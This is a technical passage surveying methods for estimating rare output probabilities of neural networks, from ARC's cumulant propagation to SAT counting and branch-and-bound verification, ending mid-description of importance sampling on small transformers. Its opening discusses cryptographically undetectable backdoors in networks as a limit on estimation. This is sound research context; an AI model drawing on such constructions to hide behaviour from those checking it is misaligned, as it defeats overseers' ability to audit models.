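Suppose no polynomial-time algorithm can tell honestly trained networks from backdoored ones, even given the weights. Any fast estimator must give nearly the same distribution of answers for both, since otherwise its answers could be used to tell them apart. If the hidden behaviour has probability zero in honest networks and a tiny positive probability in backdoored ones, the estimator can't have a small relative error on both. The generator networks are an example, with the seed as the key. The two probabilities can differ only slightly, because sampling would detect a difference of, say, 1 per cent.

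All this assumes that one run of the network shows whether the behaviour occurs. Suppose we ask instead how often a random input has a close neighbour with the opposite label. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, in which no input has such a neighbour. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, every input to a backdoored classifier would have one. A fast estimator could not tell the two kinds of network apart, so it would have a large additive error on at least one of them. Sampling would not solve this, because checking even one input means searching through its neighbours.

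It is less clear that their actual constructions create such a gap. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so networks of that kind are already fragile without a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues plant a different backdoor in deep networks. The first layer is a fixed Gaussian matrix that compresses n whole-number inputs to m values, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The key is a vector z such that x and x + z give almost the same output for every x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find comparable pairs without the key. When m is much smaller than n, networks with and without the backdoor have almost the same distribution,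 so no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

This stronger form of undetectability is less of an obstacle to estimation. An output probability is a function of the weights, so if the weights have almost the same distribution, the true probabilities do too. Honest networks also contain such pairs, and the company's only advantage is knowing where one is. Estimation is limited when two families of networks have different probabilities but no fast algorithm can tell the families apart.

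We can infer little from these results about networks in which gradient descent adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors survive further training, and Bogdanov and colleagues keep the first layer fixed in their construction. A client who supplies the random numbers and verifies the training would also rule out backdoors that depend on tampered randomness. The network would then come from the distribution that honest training produces, so an average-case guarantee for that distribution would apply.

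### What an average-case estimator can still promise

In the generator example, each kind of network is easy to handle separately.

| How y is chosen | Probability of output 1 | Estimate with small relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | Almost always 0 | Answer 0 |
| From G with a random seed | At least 2^(−n) | Answer 2^(−n), if seeds rarely share an output |
| One or the other, by coin toss | 0 or at least 2^(−n) | No fast estimator succeeds on much more than half |

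An estimator can therefore guarantee a small relative error for a distribution without such a disguised mixture, and a small mean squared error for the mixture. If no two seeds share an output, a constant estimate of 2^(−n)/2 has a mean squared error of 2^(−2n)/4. Sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about 2^(−n)/(2N), which is larger unless N exceeds 2^(n+1). The constant estimate thus has a smaller error than any feasible amount of sampling, although it contains no information about the particular network. To do better on individual networks, an estimator would need extra information such as the seed, which can be checked with one run. The no-coincidence conjecture, discussed later, concerns whether such information exists more generally.

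For some random networks, even exponentially small probabilities are predictable. In the Gaussian layer of Bogdanov and colleagues, when m is much smaller than n, the number of vectors z that the matrix maps close to zero is near its average for most matrices. We can therefore calculate the probability that a random z is one of them from the matrix's dimensions, the range of z and the required closeness, without looking at the weights. Finding one such z is still believed to be infeasible. No result here rules out estimating the average output of a fully random ReLU network with less compute than sampling needs, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* attempts this for wide networks.

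## Can the average output of a random network be computed without sampling?

The average output of a random network can be estimated without sampling if the network is wide, has few layers and has independent Gaussian weights. In May 2026, Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer, George Robinson, Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, published an algorithm that does this without running the network. Their paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proves that for a fixed number of layers the algorithm is more efficient than Monte Carlo sampling once the network is wide enough. In their experiments, the advantage shrinks quickly as layers are added.

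### One network at a time

The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, n outputs and no biases. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs. The algorithm is scored by its squared error, averaged over many draws of the weights.

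The task is to estimate each network's average output over random inputs, and the average over random weights is used only to score the estimates. Much of the theory of wide networks instead studies how the output on a fixed input varies over random weights. That would give no information here, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative and the average over all networks is therefore exactly 0. An individual network's average output is usually not 0. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, its typical size is 0.8, while the output on a single random input has a variance of about 1.4. Always answering 0 is therefore about as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on two random inputs, and any serious method has to be much more accurate than that.

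### A small network by hand

Every neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer before it. In a wide random network this sum has many terms, none of which dominates, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when the input is random. If a sum Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is exactly Gaussian, then

average of ReLU(Y) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For μ = 1 and σ = 2 this gives 0.691 + 0.704, or about 1.40. Applying ReLU to the mean would give only 1, because it ignores that ReLU cuts off the negative values. A similar formula gives the average of ReLU(Y)², and so the variance.

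These formulas are enough to follow a signal through a network, one layer at a time. Take a network with two Gaussian inputs x1 and x2 and two hidden layers:

- z1 = x1 and z2 = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2, which both have variance 1 and have covariance 0.6.
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2).
- output = ReLU(h1 − h2).

Since z1 and z2 are exactly Gaussian, h1 and h2 each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their difference has mean 0, and its variance depends on their covariance. We can approximate that covariance by multiplying the covariance of z1 and z2 by the probability that each neuron is active, which gives 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15. The variance of h1 − h2 is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15, or about 0.382. If we treat h1 − h2 as Gaussian, the formula for the average of a ReLU gives √0.382 × 0.399, or 0.246.

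The true average is available for comparison, because the output equals max(0, z1, z2) − max(0, z2) and both parts have closed forms.

| Method | Variance of h1 − h2 | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the covariance | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Approximate the covariance | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Compute the covariance exactly | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| True value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call the methods in the first two rows mean propagation and covariance propagation. The estimate of 0.246 is about as accurate as averaging 28 random runs of this network. Most of the remaining error comes from the Gaussian approximation, since h1 − h2 is exactly 0 whenever both neurons are inactive, which happens 35 per cent of the time, while a Gaussian variable has zero probability of being exactly 0. With 256 neurons instead of two, the sum would be much closer to Gaussian.

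Several groups had derived such formulas before. According to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Frey and Hinton worked out the mean and variance of a ReLU of a Gaussian in 1999. Gast and Roth propagated means and variances through whole networks in 2018, and Wright and colleagues added a formula for covariances in 2024. Kuang and Lin (2026) compute the covariances exactly, as in the third row of the table. Computing them exactly makes little difference in a wide random network, because two neurons in the same layer typically have a correlation of only about 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 this correlation is 1/16, and for neurons with mean 0 the largest term the simple approximation omits is then only 2 per cent of the covariance.

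### Beyond the Gaussian approximation

To become more accurate, the estimate has to record how each layer's distribution differs from a Gaussian. The algorithm does this with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of random variables are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher ones follow from the partition formula, which writes the average of a product as a sum over all ways of splitting its factors into groups. For three variables there are five ways:

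E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X,Y,Z).

The last term is the third-order cumulant, the part of the average that doesn't come from the means and covariances. It is zero for a Gaussian. In the example, setting all three variables to h1 gives 0.798 = 0.399³ + 3 × 0.341 × 0.399 + κ, so κ is 0.326.

Cumulants are easy to compute through a weight matrix. The third-order cumulant of a weighted sum of independent terms is the sum of the terms' third-order cumulants, each multiplied by the cube of its weight. Weights are about 1/√n in size, so each of the n contributions is about n^(−3/2). The contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so the total is about 1/n. It shrinks as n grows, as the central limit theorem predicts, which is why a few cumulants describe a wide layer well.

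ReLU is harder, because cumulants combine well with sums and products but not with a function that has a corner. The algorithm therefore replaces ReLU by a polynomial. A Taylor series would not work at the corner, so it uses a Hermite expansion, which gives the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error under a Gaussian with the neuron's own mean and variance. For a standard Gaussian, the best quadratic is

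ReLU(z) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5·z + 0.199·z².

The coefficients of this expansion also give the covariance of two activations as a series. In the example, where the weighted sums have a covariance of 0.6, the first two terms are 0.150 and 0.029, the rest are small, and the total is 0.180. The earlier approximation of 0.15 was the first term alone. For higher orders, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove a general formula that expresses each cumulant of the activations as a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and cumulants of the weighted sums.

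The full algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Choose a highest order K. A larger K takes more time and, in a wide network, gives a smaller error.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input. Each coordinate has variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
3. At each weight matrix, combine the cumulants with the weights, as for the third-order cumulant above.
4. At each activation function, apply the formula for activations and leave out the terms that are too small to matter.
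5. After the last weight matrix, report the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed cumulant propagation in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fischer and colleagues applied it to neural networks in the same year, also using Hermite expansions, but their implementation and error analysis did not go beyond covariances.

#### Two corrections

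In this simple form, the algorithm has an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The error comes from cumulants in which the same neuron occurs more than once. The series for the covariance of two different neurons converges quickly because their correlation is small, but a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the later terms matter too when computing its variance. For h1, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341. If the next neuron's weighted sum has mean 0, its estimated average after ReLU is therefore 14 per cent too low at any width.

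The first correction treats repeated neurons separately. The variance of h1 is the average of h1² minus the square of the average of h1, and the Gaussian formulas give both. Similarly, κ(h1, h1, h2) equals κ(h1², h2) − 2·E[h1]·κ(h1, h2), and no cumulant on the right-hand side contains the same neuron twice. The paper calls cumulants of powers, such as κ(h1², h2), "power cumulants". Using them moves the slowly converging part of the series into a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate directly.

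The other correction applies when K is odd. Fourth-order cumulants are usually smaller than third-order ones, about n^(−3/2) compared with 1/n. But those in which every neuron occurs an even number of times, such as κ(zi, zi, zj, zj), are also about 1/n, and an algorithm that stops at the third order would miss them. There are about n² of these, but a random weight matrix mixes them so evenly that the algorithm only needs to track their sum, called the full trace. Mean propagation already includes the simplest case, because it tracks each layer's average variance along with the means.

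#### Storing the cumulants more cheaply

A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 pairs and about 16.8 million triples, so the third-order cumulants take up a lot of space and time. They contain much less information than that, however. If the weighted sums are Gaussian, the third-order cumulant of three different activations hi, hj and hk is approximately the sum of three products of the form

ci · dj · ck · Cov(zi, zj) · Cov(zj, zk),

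one for each choice of the neuron in the middle, where c and d are Hermite coefficients. All 16.8 million values therefore follow from the table of covariances. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues show that the cumulants of order K, for K of at least 3, have a factorised representation with about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K, and that it survives every step of the algorithm. This makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing its answer. The price is that the cost now grows with the square of the number of layers. By their operation counts, the factorised version with K = 3 is about five times cheaper than the original at width 256 with four hidden layers, and the two break even at about 27 layers.

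### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers and let the width n grow. They also require the activation functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe that more work would remove this restriction. The permitted error ε can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^k for some fixed k.

Under these conditions, the first theorem states that the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling takes the same time up to a constant, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² multiplications each. The second theorem adds the condition that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The factorised algorithm then takes O(n/ε²) time, which is n times faster than sampling.

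The proof depends mainly on the mean squared error being O(1/n^K), where K is the highest order, and the basic algorithm taking about n^(K+1) steps.

| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorised algorithm | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

In the table, even the basic algorithm is n times faster than sampling. The first theorem guarantees a smaller speedup because K must be a whole number. If the permitted error is slightly below 1/n², the basic algorithm needs K = 3 and takes n⁴ steps, only slightly fewer than sampling. The factorised version takes n³ steps for K = 3, so it is still at least n times faster than sampling for errors between those in the table.

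To prove the error rate, the paper first bounds the size of the true cumulants in every layer. It then shows, one layer at a time, that the terms the algorithm drops are small and that errors from earlier layers do not grow with n. The constants in these bounds depend on the number of layers, and the theorems do not give their size at any particular width.

### How it performs at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. To get the right answers to compare against, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues ran each network on 2^34 random inputs, about 17 billion. They divided every squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N. They compared methods using the same number of arithmetic operations for each.

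At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling. With four hidden layers, their errors were 10 to 100 times smaller, and in some cases more than 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithm had larger errors than sampling once K reached 4. With a single hidden layer, the algorithm is exact, as the closed form given earlier implies.

Quasi-Monte Carlo can improve sampling by choosing inputs that are spread more evenly than random ones. It reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10, so a weak baseline does not fully explain the advantage at two layers.

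In wide networks, the error fell with width in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, a larger K sometimes made the estimate worse. When the researchers removed the two corrections, the error stopped falling with width, which confirms that the corrections are necessary. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. The tanh networks needed random biases, because without them every average output is zero by symmetry.

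The comparison by arithmetic operations favours the new algorithm. Cumulants don't depend on the order of the neurons, so a careful program could compute each one once. The existing program computes many of them repeatedly, but the researchers didn't count the repeats. On a modern graphics processor, the algorithm still beat sampling on running time for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, reports that it is often slower than sampling overall. Most of the algorithm's running time goes into a small share of the operations, which the program runs inefficiently, so better code could close much of the gap.

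Cumulant propagation can also estimate the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. Its advantage over sampling was larger for this task than for estimating averages.

#### Training with the estimate

The estimate is a smooth function of the weights, so a computer can calculate how to change the weights to reduce it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used this to train a small "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They treated the two as one larger network with a shared input, estimated the means and covariances of all outputs, and used these to calculate the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. Ordinary training estimated the same quantity from 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation as their method.

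Both methods worked, but training with the estimate was slightly less efficient. This may be because the student stops being a random network as soon as training starts, so the guarantees no longer apply. It may also be because errors from random inputs differ at every step and partly cancel out, while the errors of a deterministic estimate can push training in the same direction each time.

### Why depth is a problem

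Sampling needs no more runs for a deep network than for a shallow one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this bound.

If the conjecture gives the right rate, we can work out when the algorithm should lose. For K of at least 3, the factorised version takes about n^K · L² operations, and one run of the network takes about n² · L. So it costs as much as n^(K−2) · L runs. Dividing the error of that many random runs by (L/n)^K gives an advantage of about

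n² / L^(K+1),

apart from constants. At width 256 and K = 3, this is 4,096 for two hidden layers and 256 for four. For eight layers and K = 4 it is only 2, which the constants can easily turn into a loss. For 32 layers and K = 3 it is 0.06. Raising K doesn't help, because each further order divides the advantage by L again. The way to keep an advantage in a deeper network is to make it wider.

ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". In June 2026 it announced a public contest to improve them, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and the next round raised the number of layers to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and they reported that sampling-based entries scored best at this depth.

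One such write-up, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (2026), uses another property of ReLU networks without biases, which is that doubling the input doubles the output. The average output over Gaussian inputs is therefore the average length of an input, about 15.98 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over inputs of length 1. This accounts exactly for the randomness in the input's length, so the estimator only has to average over its direction. The contestant claims that the result is nearly optimal.

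### Random half-spaces

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simpler problem that ARC studied before the work on deeper networks. Given k random directions v1 to vk in n dimensions, the problem is to find the probability that a random input x has a non-negative weighted sum with each of them. This is the volume of an intersection of half-spaces, or the probability that all k neurons in a single random ReLU layer are active. The earlier example with comparisons between inputs showed that computing such probabilities exactly is #P-hard for a layer of many neurons with chosen weights.

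Let h_t(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t, and 0 otherwise. The product of all these functions is 1 exactly on the intersection, so its average is the answer. Written out in full, the product becomes far too complicated. ARC's algorithm therefore simplifies it after every factor:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current function by the next h_t.
3. Replace the result by the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to it in mean squared error.
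4. After the last half-space, report the exact average of the polynomial.

We can do this by hand for two half-spaces. Let z1 and z2 be the two weighted sums, again standard Gaussians with correlation 0.6. The best degree-1 approximation to "z1 is at least 0" is 1/2 + 0.399·z1. Multiplying this by the second function and averaging gives 1/4 + 0.6 × 0.399² = 0.345. The true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(0.6)/(2π) = 0.352. With degree 0, the algorithm would treat the half-spaces as independent and return 0.25.

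The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions with an ε of 0.01, d is 2, so the polynomials can be quadratic. A straightforward fit of each polynomial would take about 1/ε⁴ steps, which is too slow to match sampling. ARC writes the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which reduces the total time to about k · (log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with k · n/ε² for sampling.

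This guarantee also holds on average over random half-spaces. Gunluk's deterministic algorithm approximates the volume of a cube cut by certain constraints to within any chosen relative error. Its guarantee holds for every instance, but the number of constraints must stay fixed as the dimension grows. ARC's method allows many constraints but requires them to be random.

#### Formulas and permanents

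ARC also claimed to have extended the method to two other problems, the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random CNF formula and the permanent of a random matrix whose entries are 1 or −1. ARC gave no proofs in the 2025 post but said that details would follow.

Some of the proofs have since appeared. Those for layered networks are in the May 2026 paper, at least for polynomial activation functions. For the other problems, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from May 2026, links to four sets of internal notes and mentions a paper that ARC "may not get around to" for some time. The notes cover half-spaces, permanents, and formulas with three literals per clause, for which there are now two algorithms. ARC reports that its algorithms match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors for half-spaces and formulas. These claims have had less scrutiny than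 a published proof would get.

The result on permanents is weaker than it sounds. The permanent of an n by n matrix is a sum of n! products. ARC notes that if the entries are randomly 1 or −1, these products are uncorrelated, which makes it trivial to match sampling. The average of the products has mean 0 and variance 1/n!, so always estimating it as 0 is more accurate than averaging N randomly chosen products, unless N is close to n!. For a 20 by 20 matrix, n! is about 2.4 × 10^18. Matching sampling is harder for matrices with entries 0 and 1, because their products are correlated, and ARC's algorithm still does worse than sampling on them.

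A method that matches sampling estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula to within a small additive error. If the formula has 1,000 random clauses, and a random assignment satisfies each with probability 7/8, a natural first guess for this fraction is (7/8)^1000, or about 10^(−58). This is far smaller than the typical error, so an estimate can be accurate without showing whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

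### Why #P-hardness still stands

The theorems for cumulant propagation only cover errors down to 1/n^k, which sampling already reaches in polynomial time on these networks. The #P-hardness proofs require far smaller errors, such as 2^(−n), so the task that cumulant propagation solves is not #P-hard.

The guarantee also covers only most random networks, so it doesn't limit the error on a network built to encode a formula. Mean propagation treats brackets that share a variable as independent, which is why it gave 9/16 instead of 5/8 for the formula with three variables. Tracking covariances would catch this mistake, but a formula with hundreds of clauses can have dependence that involves many variables at once and that no low-order cumulant detects, a problem sampling doesn't have.

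Even for random networks, several cases are open. Nobody knows whether a non-sampling algorithm can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, for example in proportion to the width, or when the network is narrow. If the width stays at 16 and the permitted error keeps shrinking, the algorithm has to keep raising K, and the theorems no longer guarantee that this helps. For half-spaces, ARC believes it can handle some distributions that favour one direction over the others, but not Gaussian directions with arbitrary covariances.

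Recurrent networks are likely to be harder still, because they apply the same weights at every step. In a layered network, each weight matrix is independent of everything computed before it, so the contributions to a sum cancel reliably. A recurrent network's state already depends on the weights that will be applied to it next. Such networks can also perform any computation, given enough memory and time, and ARC expects interesting structure to arise by chance far more often in them than in layered networks.

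Training breaks the same independence because it adjusts all the weights together until the output has a desired property. According to ARC, some high-order cumulants can then become much more important than the low-order ones the algorithm keeps. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones matter.

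## What can be computed for trained networks today?

No known method gives a guarantee for trained networks like the one cumulant propagation gives for random networks. Existing methods either prove bounds on the output probability of a small network or estimate it for a larger one without bounding the error. The proofs cover networks with up to a few hundred neurons in most tests, and only about five to ten inputs when the inputs are real numbers. The estimates extend to small language models and to probabilities near one in a billion.

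### Counting with a SAT solver

We can write a binarised network as a CNF formula, so software that counts a formula's solutions can also count the inputs that produce a given output. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a program based on this idea.

Each neuron outputs 1 if enough of its inputs have the right value, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has three inputs and a threshold of two. The clause (NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR y) forces its output y to be 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and (x1 OR x2 OR NOT y) forces y to be 0 if both are 0. Four more clauses do the same for the other two pairs. This method is infeasible for larger neurons, since one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 51 would need about 2 × 10^29 clauses. The usual solution adds helper variables that keep a running count. One such variable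 might record whether at least 3 of the first 10 inputs are 1. About 5,000 helper variables are enough for the 100-input neuron.

The formula can have more solutions than the network has qualifying inputs, because one input may be compatible with several settings of the helper variables. Baluta and colleagues therefore count only the distinct settings of the input bits. They prove that, under their encoding, every qualifying input extends to at least one solution of the formula and no other input extends to any, which makes this count correct.

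NPAQ then estimates the count with the hashing method described earlier, which combines random parity constraints with a SAT solver. The user chooses ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. Guaranteeing this for every network is NP-hard, so the SAT solver's search can take exponential time.

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 1,056 formulas made from 84 networks trained on handwritten digits or census records. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Writing a formula took less than a minute, and NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of the formulas within 24 hours each. Its running time did not depend on the size of the count, which is its main advantage over sampling when the output is rare.

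Among other things, Baluta and colleagues used the counts to measure how many slightly altered images a network misclassifies. An image with 100 black-and-white pixels has about 75 million variants that differ from it in exactly five pixels. They tested two training methods meant to make networks more robust to such changes, and found that the resulting networks were less robust than the one trained normally.

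The method relies on each neuron passing on a single bit. One could also write the arithmetic of an ordinary ReLU network as a formula, but each multiplication would take hundreds of gates or more. Converting the network to a binarised one first doesn't solve this. Marzari and colleagues note that the two networks generally violate a requirement on different inputs.

### Cutting up the input space

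For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues count the inputs that violate a requirement by dividing up the input space. Their exact program starts with a box containing all permitted inputs and uses a standard verifier to check whether any input in the box violates the requirement and whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates it, the violation rate in the box is 0. If no input satisfies it, the rate is 100 per cent. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

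For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the computation took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs and hidden layers of the same size, the program had not produced an answer after 24 hours.

Their approximate program, CountingProVe, follows only one path through the cuts:

1. Run an exact counter on the current box for a fraction of a second. If it finishes, go to step 4.
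2. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box at their median, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
3. Toss a coin to decide which side to keep, and return to step 1.
4. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations in the remaining box by 2^s. Then divide by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin.

A violating input survives each coin toss with probability 1/2, so it survives all s tosses with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s corrects for this, so the result in step 4 is on average the true count divided by 2^β, even if the cuts are badly balanced.

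This average is enough to prove a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, a number that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. One run therefore exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues set β to 0.02, so this limit is 98.6 per cent and a single run guarantees very little. But they make 350 runs and keep the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. That happens with probability at most 2^(−7), or 0.8 per cent. Using the same method to count the inputs that satisfy the requirement gives an upper bound on the violations.

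CountingProVe took about two hours for the networks with five inputs and five hours for one with ten inputs. For the ACAS Xu networks it took about four hours each. In one case it computed that between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of inputs violate the requirement.

This is much faster than exact counting, but plain sampling would have been faster still. By Hoeffding's inequality, 11,774 random inputs give a 99 per cent confidence interval three percentage points wide, and a computer can run a network of this size on that many inputs in about a second. Each of the two intervals has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so the longer calculation gives no stronger guarantee.

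CountingProVe is also a poor choice for rare outputs. If the final box contains no violations in even one of the 350 runs, the lower bound is zero. This becomes likely when violations are so rare that step 2 finds none, because the program then cuts the box at random. The upper bound is about 1.4 per cent even for a network without violations, because with β at 0.02 the program is designed to underestimate the share of safe inputs by at least 1.4 per cent on average.

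### Branch and bound

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) also cuts the input space into boxes, but its program can stop at any time and report bounds that are certain to contain the probability. The program replaces the verifier's search with a quick calculation of the smallest and largest output a box could produce.

The simplest such calculation is interval arithmetic, which passes a range through the network one operation at a time. The resulting bounds can be much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 2, and interval arithmetic puts the difference (x + 1) − x between 0 and 2, although it is always 1. The program therefore uses CROWN, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so that terms like these can cancel. For example, if the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1,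 the output lies between the linear functions 0 and (z + 1)/2.

The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them.
3. If every input in a box qualifies, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If none does, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split the boxes that are still undecided.

Take a network with two inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, that outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and suppose an output of at least 0.3 qualifies. The true probability is the area of the triangle where x1 + x2 is at least 1.3, which is 0.245. Cutting the square into equal smaller squares gives these bounds:

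| Squares | Entirely qualifying | Entirely not qualifying | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 16 | 1 | 10 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| 64 | 10 | 43 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

The remaining uncertainty comes from squares that the line x1 + x2 = 1.3 passes through. Once the squares are small, halving their sides halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided squares. With d inputs, halving the sides multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(d−1). Making the gap between the bounds k times narrower therefore takes about k^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is exponential in d.

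#### How fast the bounds tighten

Boetius and colleagues ran their program on three ACAS Xu networks, using a desktop computer without a graphics card. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter that Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli published later in 2023 and ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
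|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

With five inputs, the estimate above predicts that 60 times as much computation narrows the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour of computation, the gap narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for the first and third networks and 7.4 for the second.

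Sampling again takes much less computation when a rough estimate of the violation rate is enough. With the 107,083 runs calculated earlier, there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the estimate is off by more than one percentage point. Branch and bound removes that remaining chance of error, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work. Their bounds can also be used to prove statements that combine several probabilities, such as a fairness rule requiring the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least, say, 80 per cent of the rate for an advantaged one. The program only has to tighten the bounds until they show whether the rule is met.

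#### Many neurons, few inputs

Boetius and colleagues tested the program's limits on networks they trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The networks used between one and eight facts about the person, and the program checked whether they met a fairness rule for men and women. It finished within 30 minutes for networks that used up to seven facts. With eight facts, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within an hour, even though the network had only ten hidden neurons.

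With four facts, the running time was about the same for a network with ten neurons as for one with 10,000. It depends on how complicated the boundary between the two answers is, and the larger networks may not have had a more complicated boundary, since they were no better at the task. A large network trained on a harder task could be much slower to check.

The program can handle any input distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to compute. This includes independent inputs and correlated Gaussian inputs, because a linear layer added before the network can produce the correlated inputs from independent ones.

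### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton gave up guarantees to study networks that none of these programs could handle. They asked how often a small language model, given random text, ranks a particular rare token as the most likely next token.

The experiments used three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from the eight distributions mentioned earlier. Some of these distributions produced text resembling Python code or Spanish, and another produced prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and the word "for".

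To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). The measured values are rough at the low end, since a token with probability 10^(−9) appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use about 2^16 (65,536) runs per token, which is too few for most of the tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

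#### Searching for the inputs

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, the reweighting method that Boyd used for generated text. Suppose a token appears exactly when three positions in the input hold three particular words, each independently with probability 1/1,000. The token's probability is then 10^(−9). If we raise the probability of each word to 1/2, one run in eight produces the token. We weight each of those runs by (0.001/0.5)^3, or 8 × 10^(−9), so the average over all runs is 10^(−9), the token's original probability.

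The hard part is finding which tokens to favour. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the network's gradient, which indicates how much each possible replacement of a token would raise the target token's score. It makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position, draws 256 new inputs and updates the gradients, and it repeats these steps 256 times.

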